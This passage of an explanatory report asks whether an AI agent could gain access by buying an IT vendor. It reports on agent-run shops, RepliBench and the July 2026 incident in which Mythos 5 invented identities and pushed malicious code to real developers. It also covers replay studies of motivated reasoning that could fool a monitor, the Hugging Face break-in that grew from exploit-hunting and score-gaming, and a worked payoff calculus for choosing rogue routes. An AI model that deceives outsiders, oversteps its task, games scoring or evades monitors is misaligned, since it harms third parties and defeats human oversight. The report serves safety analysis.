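If the form named a human as the responsible party, it was most likely Justice Conder, who built ClawBank through a company called Fraction Software in Kent, Ohio. BlockEden.xyz, which is enthusiastic about Manfred, concludes that either ClawBank named Conder or another human, in which case a human officially controls the company, or the form contained something the tax authority would consider inaccurate. The bank account raises the same question, because US banks must identify the people behind a business account. ClawBank said only that the company operates within existing US rules, with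 ownership and tax rules applying "where required".

The first possibility is much more plausible, since it doesn't require anyone to have misled the government or the bank. If so, Manfred handled the paperwork for a company that a human controls, as a formation service would. Someone who wanted dozens of shell companies could have an agent fill in all the forms, though each company would still need a responsible party.

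The second announcement came in June, when ClawBank and Shodai, a company that turns legal agreements into executable code, said that two AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract without human involvement. The agents agreed on the work, price, deadlines and conditions for accepting the result, according to iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026). They signed with a standard electronic signature. Conder said that it was not a scripted demonstration and that he had given the agents one objective, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

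So a human chose the goal, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act had made this kind of contract legally possible long before 2026. The negotiation is more interesting, because the agents apparently had to work out for themselves what to trade and on what terms. But ClawBank had developed the agents on both sides, and an agent from the same developer is much easier to deal with than the owner of an IT firm, who might haggle, ask where the money came from or refuse to sell to a stranger.

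The responsible-party rule would also apply to a takeover. A business must tell the tax authority within 60 days when its responsible party changes, so whoever bought the accounting practice's IT firm would have to name a human. But the rule depends heavily on applicants telling the truth. Manfred's number reportedly arrived within seconds, too fast for anyone to investigate who really controls a company. A proper identity check on the named person would make the rule harder to evade.

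The practice could not look up the new name, because the tax authority keeps such records confidential. But the practice's contract could require the IT firm to identify its responsible party and to report any change before the new person's staff log in.

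## What have AI agents done so far?

AI agents have run small shops with a lot of human help, which gives some idea of whether an agent could handle the business side of a purchase. In July 2026, one agent invented several people to get malicious code into a real software project. It was only trying to finish a test, but the case shows how far an agent may go in deceiving outsiders.

### Running a shop

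In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run real businesses, put a Claude model in charge of a snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, called Project Vend, lasted about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a chat program. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and played the wholesalers, because Claudius could not actually email anyone outside. The shop started with about $1,000 and lost more than $200.

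Some of Claudius's mistakes would be serious in a company purchase. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, it only made a note of the request. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also insisted that it had signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*, a claim that would probably have led a seller's lawyer to end the talks.

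The results improved in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models and better record-keeping mostly stopped the losses. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to routine procedures, such as checking an item's cost before quoting a price. It had also added a second agent as chief executive, but that agent approved requests for leniency far more often than it refused them, and Anthropic thought the business might have started making money despite it. Customers could still manipulate the agents, and one employee persuaded Claudius that colleagues had elected him chief executive. The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, where reporters forged board documents to take authority away from the chief executive agent. The machine gave away its inventory and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

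Both tricks were fake changes of control, and the agents believed them. If an agent with the same weakness tried to buy the accounting practice's IT firm, it could easily pay a seller who didn't own the firm. But the 2025 models are well behind current ones, so these failures are poor evidence of what would fool an agent today.

Andon Labs has since set up a real shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna. Luna decides what to sell and, unlike Claudius, manages strangers it hired to work there. Andon Labs took out the three-year lease and provided the legal entity behind the shop. An agent acting alone would find a legal entity much harder to get than stock or staff.

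### Money and identity checks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured some of these harder steps in *RepliBench*, published in April 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks covered what an agent would need to copy itself and keep running, including obtaining money and computing power. The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had also run the first snack shop. When allowed ten attempts at a task, it succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. The agents could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with the identity checks that financial services require.

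By the end of 2025 the institute was reporting success rates of about 60% on tests of this kind, up from about 5% in 2023. Current agents would probably do better. But passing a simulated identity check doesn't show that an agent could open a real bank account, because a real bank can call back a week later with more questions.

### The July 2026 incident

The best evidence of how agents act towards real outsiders comes from a UK AISI test that went wrong. The institute was measuring how well models can break into computer networks, and it asked each agent to find a protected piece of data on a small network it had built for the test. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went outside the task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6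 Sol.

Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models never did it in their 44 runs. Most of the 17 acts came from one agent's continuous effort, so they weren't 17 separate incidents.

The conditions made this more likely than in ordinary use. The institute had given the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some of the task instructions also wrongly declared off limits the part of the network that the agent had to go through. Anthropic said this made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

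The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behavior, since UK AISI says that in some runs the agent behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The institute had not prohibited deception either, because it had assumed that a model's training made such an instruction unnecessary.

#### The fake contributors

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It noticed that a machine on the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where developers share code, and guessed that the machine downloaded software from a project there. If it could get malicious code into that project, the machine might install it. The project Mythos 5 picked belonged to developers unconnected to the test.

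Mythos 5 opened an account, proposed a code change containing malicious code, and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer ran some of the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Mythos 5 then made up a second person to vouch for the change by email and on the project's public page. It told one of the developers, "I don't think your warning is fair."

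When a reviewer pointed out problems, Mythos 5 called them an honest mistake. It then pretended to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back in, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change, but Mythos 5 kept pressing until it reached its limit on how much text it could process, which ended the run.

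XenoSpectrum also describes the other eight runs. In five of them, Mythos 5 tried to plant hidden instructions for AI tools that might review its code. In others, it put up a fake payment page to spread malware, or tried to log in to a real developer's account. No investigator has found that Mythos 5 got into a system or caused real harm through any of these attempts.

#### How people caught it

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. The team was relying on general network monitoring because nobody had set up a way to monitor the agents as they worked.

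One person on the project tested the code safely and another refused to approve it. Neither needed to know who the contributor was, or that it was an AI. UK AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert. A tired or short-handed maintainer might have approved the change, as the XZ Utils maintainer eventually gave in to a much more patient impostor.

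#### How close it came to being a vendor

The AI agent Mythos 5 invented identities without being asked when that seemed to help it finish a task. It wrote as several people, answered objections, and kept going after someone publicly exposed it. An agent posing as a contractor would need all of these skills.

The deception failed, however, and it left out much of what a contractor does. Mythos 5 didn't apply for a job, negotiate a price or sign a contract, and it bought nothing. Its whole effort took place within four days, much less time than Jia Tan spent on XZ Utils, and it asked strangers to trust it almost at once.

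There is no sign that the agent was pursuing anything beyond the flag. UK AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent's persistence at its assigned task. However, a false identity can outlive the agent that created it. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. The later agents had the same task, so the handover isn't evidence of a plan that went beyond it.

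Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", where alignment means that a model reliably acts as people intend. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic rated it about as severe as an earlier case in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library during another test. Anthropic judged the dishonesty worse this time but the overreach somewhat milder, since Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first. The company had never seen this kind of deception aimed at real people before, either in incidents or in its own tests.

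Anthropic also said that its safeguards for Fable 5, a model on general release, would have flagged the behaviour immediately if they had been switched on. Anthropic has an interest in that being true, but the claim is plausible because such filters are designed to detect this sort of malicious code. They would be less useful against an agent that writes polite emails to the owner of an IT firm.

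### Did it think the people were real?

Mythos 5 described the maintainers as "personas", characters it said the institute had invented for the test. If it honestly believed this, the incident would be a misunderstanding, and better information should prevent another. In October 2026, the institute and Anthropic each published experiments that tested this by replaying the run in a simulation without internet access.

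#### Telling it the truth

When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited Mythos 5's summary at the point in the run where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They first removed language that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue 25 times for each number of clarifications.

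Adding all 16 clarifications did not change what Mythos 5 did, and it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so Mythos 5 did not necessarily deliver malicious code every time.

The researchers also stopped some replays to ask Mythos 5 about the situation. Given about four clarifications, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Its answers improved with more information, but its behaviour did not change. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said attacking would do harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

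Interviewing an AI-run vendor is therefore a poor way to vet it. The accounting practice could ask an agent whether it would ever open client files without permission and get a sensible answer, but learn little about what the agent would do halfway through a difficult job.

Ordering Mythos 5 not to attack worked much better than giving it information. When the researchers added a section with this order to the model's own notes, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays, down from 25. They find it worrying that the number wasn't zero, and with so few replays the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. But the drop is large, and the notes are a less prominent place for an order than the instructions an operator would normally write. The practice should therefore tell an agent explicitly which systems it must not touch. It should also block access to them, since the order still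 failed in about one in eight replays.

#### Early and late corrections

Anthropic's replays suggest that Mythos 5 was easier to deter before the attack than during it. Bot Mutiny reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the run. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark that real people could get hurt into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic edited the record to show that the model was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

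This fits the institute's result, because its replays also began after the model had started acting against the maintainer. Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 responds more to its own earlier doubts than to evidence, regardless of when either appears. Anthropic's successful edit made the model appear to have already thought about harm, whereas the institute added facts and left the model to draw its own conclusions.

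If momentum is the main cause, checks at the start of a task are more useful than later ones. Requiring a person to approve an agent's first contact with an outside company could stop a deception that the agent would be very unlikely to abandon by itself. Even when models gave up the attack in the institute's replays, they typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place.

#### Bad reasons

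Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task and then finds reasons for it. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave reasons that didn't support the answer. They list 15 kinds of such reasons. The most common, in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers now have one too. In 12% of responses, Mythos 5 treated the date as suspicious because it was 2026, even though it had gone into service in June 2026.

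All the bad reasons were for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers treat this as a sign of bias, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so good reasons were available for the right answer, and a model that concluded the maintainer was simulated could hardly avoid giving bad ones.

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step of an attack, and it increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. They then had another model review what Mythos 5 had seen along the way in 25 replays. The new evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays and towards a link in only one, so Mythos 5 was becoming surer that the maintainer was simulated as the evidence against this grew.

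The researchers think training may be responsible. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks, it may favour a model that can convince itself that a useful shortcut is harmless. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic had itself named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

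Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor, the second AI model that companies increasingly use to read an agent's reasoning and flag anything alarming. If the agent writes that its target is a fictional character, the monitor may accept that. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a different incident for this reason. In the July case, network traffic and the code itself revealed the agent's actions, regardless of what it believed about the maintainer.

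Models also make this mistake outside tests. OpenAI examined its own staff's use of its models and found that in 0.76% of cases, the model showed signs of thinking that its real work was a simulation. An agent negotiating with a real company might likewise think the company's owner is simulated.

### Do newer models still do it?

The institute built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether what happened in July was a one-off. Each scenario included a security challenge and outsiders whom the agent should not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to one of those outsiders.

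| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of real runs. Its rate in these scenarios is nearly three times as high, probably because every scenario began with a record of failed attempts at the challenge. The rate therefore reflects what the model does when it is stuck, and most jobs don't start that way. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

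OpenAI's models got worse with each version, going from 0% to 7% to 32%. Anthropic's models got much better after Mythos 5, and in Anthropic's own replays, newer models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 began the attack 0% to 13% of the time.

The models also differed in why they didn't attack. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 dropped the idea because it could get neither an email address nor a GitHub account, so ordinary sign-up checks do stop some agents, at least for now. Because GPT-5.5 mostly cited such obstacles, its perfect score may owe more to lack of skill than to restraint, and a more capable model that reasoned the same way could score much worse.

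Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement in its models. UK AISI is less sure, because the newer Anthropic models also suspect much more often that they are being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested might behave differently with a real customer, and these experiments can't show whether training or suspicion of testing explains the improvement. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the question matters beyond testing, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

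UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model's actions included creating fake identities. In 89% of its runs, the model said that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. It may have attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could get hurt. The attacks still broke the rules of the task, and after July nobody can assume that a model is right when it calls its targets fictional.

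All of these results come from security challenges, where the goal is to break into something. No comparable experiment seems to have given an agent an ordinary office job and tested whether it would lie to a supplier to get access it lacked. Such a test could use simulated companies, including a vendor for sale, and would be safer than the one in July.

UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of the agents. The institute is also sharing the records of the July runs with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

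## Would an agent have reason to prefer this route to hacking?

For most purposes, an agent probably has no reason to prefer this route to hacking. An agent that can break into a company's network in a few days gains little by taking weeks to buy one of the company's suppliers. A purchase makes more sense for an agent that needs access for months, or that already has a company and money to spend.

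### What a contract offers

A vendor's logins look normal, and MITRE ATT&CK notes that connections through a trusted outside company may get less scrutiny than other ways into a network. It advises defenders to look for vendor accounts that do something unusual for that account, such as gaining new privileges. The accounting practice's IT firm already handles the nightly backups, so this kind of monitoring might not detect a new owner reading them.

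Access through a job or contract can also last. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security business, investigated in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, compared with 122 days for the median North Korean IT worker. Ransomware gangs probably lower the overall median, because they reveal themselves when they demand payment. The median for cyber espionage was also 122 days, though spies often hack their way in, and one piece of malware on network equipment stayed for nearly 400 days. The long stays may therefore be due more to patience and a wish to stay hidden than to an employment contract.

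A contract also gives an agent access when the customer's software has no flaw to exploit, though attackers still seem to find plenty of flaws. Exploiting a flaw was the most common way attackers got in, accounting for 32% of Mandiant's cases. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch comes out. If AI helps defenders find and fix flaws sooner, purchases and contracts would become more attractive relative to hacking.

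So far, attackers who want a vendor's access have mostly stolen it. MITRE ATT&CK lists 14 hacking groups that went through a third party to reach their victims. It describes them breaking into the third party or misusing its access. None of the descriptions mentions buying the third party, although several groups have links to governments that could have afforded to. The catalogue draws on investigations of hacking, so it could easily miss a quiet purchase.

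### Money and computing power

An agent acting for itself might also want a company as a way to pay for the computers it runs on. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by researchers at METR, then called ARC Evals, describes this possibility under the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent capable of it could make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to get more computing power. The definition doesn't require the agent to be able to escape from its developer, because someone else might leak or steal the model.

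*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's 2024 work, adds that such an agent would have to copy itself and adapt when people tried to stop it. Copies that were better at earning money and avoiding detection would gradually replace the others. According to the survey, the agent would need to be able to complete software tasks that take weeks. In 2025, GPT-5 could complete tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes half the time, though agents have improved a lot since then.

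This gives an agent a reason to control an ordinary company, which could open a bank account and rent computers from a cloud provider, but much less reason to buy a vendor. The 1,200 office computers that the IT firm looks after would run a large AI model poorly, and the $225,000 the firm might cost would rent far better ones. The IT firm is worth buying only for something its clients have, such as their data or control of their payments.

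The evidence that agents could support themselves in this way is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They call autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it have conflicting results. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling (step-by-step accounts of how the harm would happen) among the main gaps in the evidence.

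### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had switched off its usual filters against misuse and that the test machines had no direct internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and used it to get online. They then worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the exercises, and got in using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws.

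The hacking ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Tuquero's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged 70,000 messages in a week, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. They reached some internal datasets and several of Hugging Face's credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face removed the agents, closed the flaws and told law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were.

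OpenAI first attributed the attack to the agents' fixation on solving the exercises. But METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research later found that the agents had discovered a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and that the attack grew out of this effort (Greenblatt, 2026). On either account, the agents wanted something they could copy quickly, so they had no use for a lasting business relationship with Hugging Face.

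The agents also needed somewhere to store data and a way to relay their traffic. Both are cheap to rent, but the agents used two strangers' accounts whose credentials were publicly exposed. The agents may have had no money, so this doesn't show what they would have done with a payment card.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that agents can get into a well-run technology company without its permission. It is weaker evidence that they prefer hacking, because OpenAI had set them a hacking test. An agent whose job is to run a business might think of paying for access first. Hugging Face also removed the agents within days, so this route would have failed for an agent that needed access for a year.

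### The trouble with buying a company

Turning money into a working company is hard. A buyer has to find a willing seller, explain where the money came from, get someone to sign, and then keep the staff and customers. Someone could ask questions at each step. Banks and company registries keep records that the buyer can't delete, and a dispute can add court files. Running the business also takes practical knowledge and a lot of time. An old objection to stories about AI gaining power is that no AI could build a large company behind false identities without its creators noticing.

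The objection is strongest for large companies. An agent that buys a six-person IT firm gets technicians who know the work and clients who already trust them, so it doesn't have to build anything. Raising the money may not be the hardest part either. At $30 an hour, an agent would need 7,500 hours of freelance work to earn $225,000, but fifty copies working around the clock could do that in just over six days. But they would have to find enough customers, pay for their own computing power, and get someone to let them open an account to receive the money.

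Creators also now seem less certain to notice what their agents are doing. OpenAI built the agents and ran the machines they were on, yet hundreds of the agents worked together for days on an attack. But a purchase would give people more time to notice. If it took six weeks, as the sale of Essential Plugin did, anyone who read the agent's emails in that time could stop the purchase.

Records make a buyer easier to trace, but they don't guarantee that anyone will identify the buyer, as the case of "Kris" shows.

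### When a purchase would be the best option

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyzes this kind of choice in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls an AI "rogue" if it seeks power in problematic ways that nobody intended. Such an AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about results far enough in the future to benefit from the power. It compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option.

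Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie and then live abroad under a new name. Her decision depends on what Carlsmith calls satisfaction (how happy she is in her job), ambition (how much she wants the money), inhibition (how much she dislikes lying and stealing) and failure aversion (how much she fears getting caught).

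If *p* is the chance of success, a simple way to write the comparison is that the rogue option wins when

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

Suppose an agent wants the tax returns on the accounting practice's server, and getting them is worth 100 points to it. Asking the practice for permission has an expected value of 20 points, because the practice will probably refuse. The numbers here are invented to illustrate what the choice depends on.

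| Option | Chance of success | Inhibition | Failure aversion | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for permission | – | – | – | 20 |
| Hack the server | 50% | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Buy the IT firm, starting with nothing | 10% | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Buy the IT firm, already having a company and money | 60% | 5 | 10 | 53 |

An agent that starts with nothing should hack the server. If better security cut the chance of a successful hack to 10%, hacking would be worth −9, and the agent should ask for permission. An agent that already has a company and money should buy the IT firm in either case. If the practice made asking for access easy and usually said yes, so that asking was worth 60, neither agent would have a reason to go rogue. Carlsmith calls this kind of change "option control", as distinct from "motivation control", which means changing what the AI wants.

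An agent's deadline also limits its options. Carlsmith points out that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Similarly, an agent with a few days can't use a purchase that takes weeks. Carlsmith also mentions longer jobs, such as helping a company grow over the next five years. An agent with that job might already have a budget and the authority to buy suppliers, which puts it close to the last row of the table.

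An agent's inhibitions may be the best reason to expect it to buy a company rather than hack. Carlsmith notes that an AI with many ways to gain power may find one that fits its inhibitions. Developers train agents not to break into computers, but probably give much less thought to buying companies, where nearly every step is legal. An agent might therefore refuse to hack the practice's server but see nothing wrong with buying the IT firm and reading the backups. Nobody seems to have tested this. Developers could reduce the risk by training agents not to seek more access than their task requires, even legally.

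An agent can't go to prison, but if it wants to keep running, it still has reason to avoid getting caught. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. A purchase involves many more witnesses than a hack, but a seller who turns down an offer is unlikely to call the police.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting AIs to seek power assumes that they could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI could mostly ignore the risk of failure. An agent trying to buy a small IT firm would have to take that risk into account, because it might fail to persuade the founder to sell.

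### The routes compared

The table uses the known human cases, together with what agents did in July 2026. The entries marked "estimate" are inference.

| Route | Cost | Time to get access | People involved | Traces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $15,000 to about $225,000 in two plugin sales | Six weeks for Essential Plugin | Seller, bank, someone to sign | Contract, payment, often a company register | Several cases by people, none by an agent |
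| Contract | Low, since the customer pays (estimate) | Weeks for a job (estimate), over two years for XZ Utils | Employer or maintainer, often paid helpers | Identity documents, wages, logins | Hundreds of employers hired North Korean workers; Mythos 5 posed as a contributor and failed |
| Impersonation | Very low (estimate) | Minutes for a phone call (estimate) | The person deceived | Calls, messages, logins | Voice phishing, or deception by phone, began 11% of Mandiant's cases; little evidence for agents |
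| Hacking | Computing power | Days at Hugging Face | None | Logs on the victim's machines | Common among people; agents succeeded at Hugging Face |

A criminal who directs an agent can choose any of these routes, and past cases suggest that most will hack or impersonate someone. Criminals have turned to purchases when one cheap vendor reached many customers, as with the plugins. An intelligence service can wait longer and spend more, as Crypto AG's owners did. AI could make purchases more common by making the searching, negotiating and paperwork cheaper, but this is an inference. For now, an office like the accounting practice should probably deal with unpatched software and stolen passwords before worrying about who might buy its IT firm.

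An agent that oversteps during a legitimate task will most likely use the quickest method available. The agents at Hugging Face hacked, and Mythos 5 invented contributors to a software project, both within days. Those were hacking tests, so it is an inference that agents doing ordinary office work would also choose a quick method. The most likely exception is an agent whose task already includes buying companies or hiring suppliers. It might complete a purchase that its employer had approved and then use the new firm's access without authorization.

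Any claim about what an agent with its own goal would prefer is inference. Expert opinion varies greatly even on whether AI will escape human control, according to ASIS International's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An agent that only wanted to keep running would probably rent or steal computing power. One that needed to stay inside particular organisations for years might buy a vendor, but it would first need money and a person or company to act as the buyer. An agent that could already hack its way in might decide that buying a vendor wasn't worth the extra time and witnesses.

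## Would merger or foreign-investment review notice the purchase?

Merger or foreign-investment review in the United States would almost certainly not notice the purchase. Suppose a newly formed US company pays $400,000 for a remote-support firm with administrator rights at 200 businesses, which is $2,000 per business. The new company has no other business, and its only shareholder is American. The paperwork could look the same whether the real buyer was a criminal, an AI agent or an honest investor.

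Governments examine some acquisitions for their effect on competition (merger review) and some for risks to national security (foreign-investment screening). The purchase is far too small for American merger review, and American foreign-investment screening doesn't apply to a buyer with an American owner. British rules come closer to covering the purchase.

### Merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act

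Before 1976, American companies could complete a merger before the government had a chance to examine it. Undoing a harmful merger afterwards was slow and expensive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act therefore requires the parties to a large deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and to wait before closing.

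Since 17 February 2026, the minimum deal size for a filing has been $133.9 million, about 335 times the price of the support firm. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a deal above that size and up to $535.5 million generally needs a filing only if one side has at least $267.8 million in assets or yearly sales and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties no longer matters, although some deals are exempt. The tests apply to the company at the top of each corporate group, so a large buyer can't avoid them by setting up a small subsidiary.

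These rules would cover a purchase near the top of the software supply chain, such as the $4.4 billion sale of SolarWinds. But most American deals fall outside them. The Congressional Research Service cites an FTC analysis suggesting that only 15–20% of deals are reportable. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson, 2026) gives totals of 2,006 reported deals for fiscal year 2025 and a preliminary 2,555 for fiscal 2026.

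After filing, the parties usually have to wait 30 days. If the agencies demand more documents, the parties usually have to wait another 30 days after supplying them. In about 92% of reported deals, the agencies neither investigate nor ask for anything more.

Lowering the minimum deal size wouldn't help much, because the law the agencies enforce forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly. The new company has no other business, so the sale leaves as many support firms competing for customers as before. The agencies can challenge deals below the minimum, even after closing, but only on the same grounds. They also generally can't publish the filings, so the 200 businesses wouldn't learn about the sale from one.

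The minimum applies separately to each company bought from a different owner. Someone who bought 335 unrelated support firms for $400,000 each would spend $134 million and gain administrator rights at 67,000 businesses without having to file. Congress could close this gap by requiring a buyer's purchases to be counted together. The HART Act, a Senate housing bill, would do that for homes by treating everything a buyer acquires in a calendar year as one acquisition. A similar rule for firms with privileged access would alert the agencies to a series of purchases like this, but they would still check only for harm to competition.

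### Which merger form applies

The FTC's attempt to collect more information about buyers is still being litigated. A longer notification form took effect on 10 February 2025. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had sued to stop it, and a federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026. On 19 March, the appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while it considered the case.

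The older form therefore applies again, although FTC (2026) guidance allows companies to use the longer one. MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026) reports that the appeal is on hold until 31 December. The FTC asked for the pause because it is considering another revision. Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026) says the agency aimed to publish any proposal by the end of the year. It doesn't seem to have published one by early December.

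According to FTC guidance, a company filing the older form lists everyone who holds at least 5% but less than 50% of its voting shares. For a limited partnership, it names only the general partner, who runs the partnership. A company could therefore leave out a limited partner who supplied most of the money and had a say in choosing the board.

The buyer would have to name that investor on the longer form. According to the FTC's *2025 HSR Form Updates* (2025), buyers must list limited partners who have the right to choose or veto board members. They must also describe their ownership structure, report minority shareholders at more levels of the corporate group, and identify certain officers and directors who hold similar positions elsewhere in the target's industry. Other questions cover subsidies from foreign governments of concern and earlier acquisitions.

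Both forms depend on the filer telling the truth. The threat of a penalty encourages honesty in companies that expect to stay in business. The investment firm KKR, for example, faces a proposed $250 million penalty for alleged filing violations. Such a threat would matter much less to a new company that its owner plans to abandon. Neither form is designed to show how many customers' systems the target can enter.

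In March 2026 the agencies asked the public whether the form should also cover the parties' contracts with the US government and their compliance with foreign-investment screening requirements. Information on either could alert officials to a security risk that a competition review would miss, but only in deals large enough to need a filing.

### CFIUS and foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury secretary. It considers national security rather than competition, and it has no minimum deal size. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), it can review acquisitions that could give foreigners control of a US business. It can also review some smaller investments in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure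 or sensitive personal data, as well as some property deals.

The rules apply to a "foreign person", roughly a foreign citizen, government or company, or any company that one of them controls. Control means the power to decide important matters for a business, and it can be indirect. If a foreign intelligence service set up the new US company and gave orders to its American shareholder, CFIUS would have the authority to review the purchase, but it would first have to discover the arrangement.

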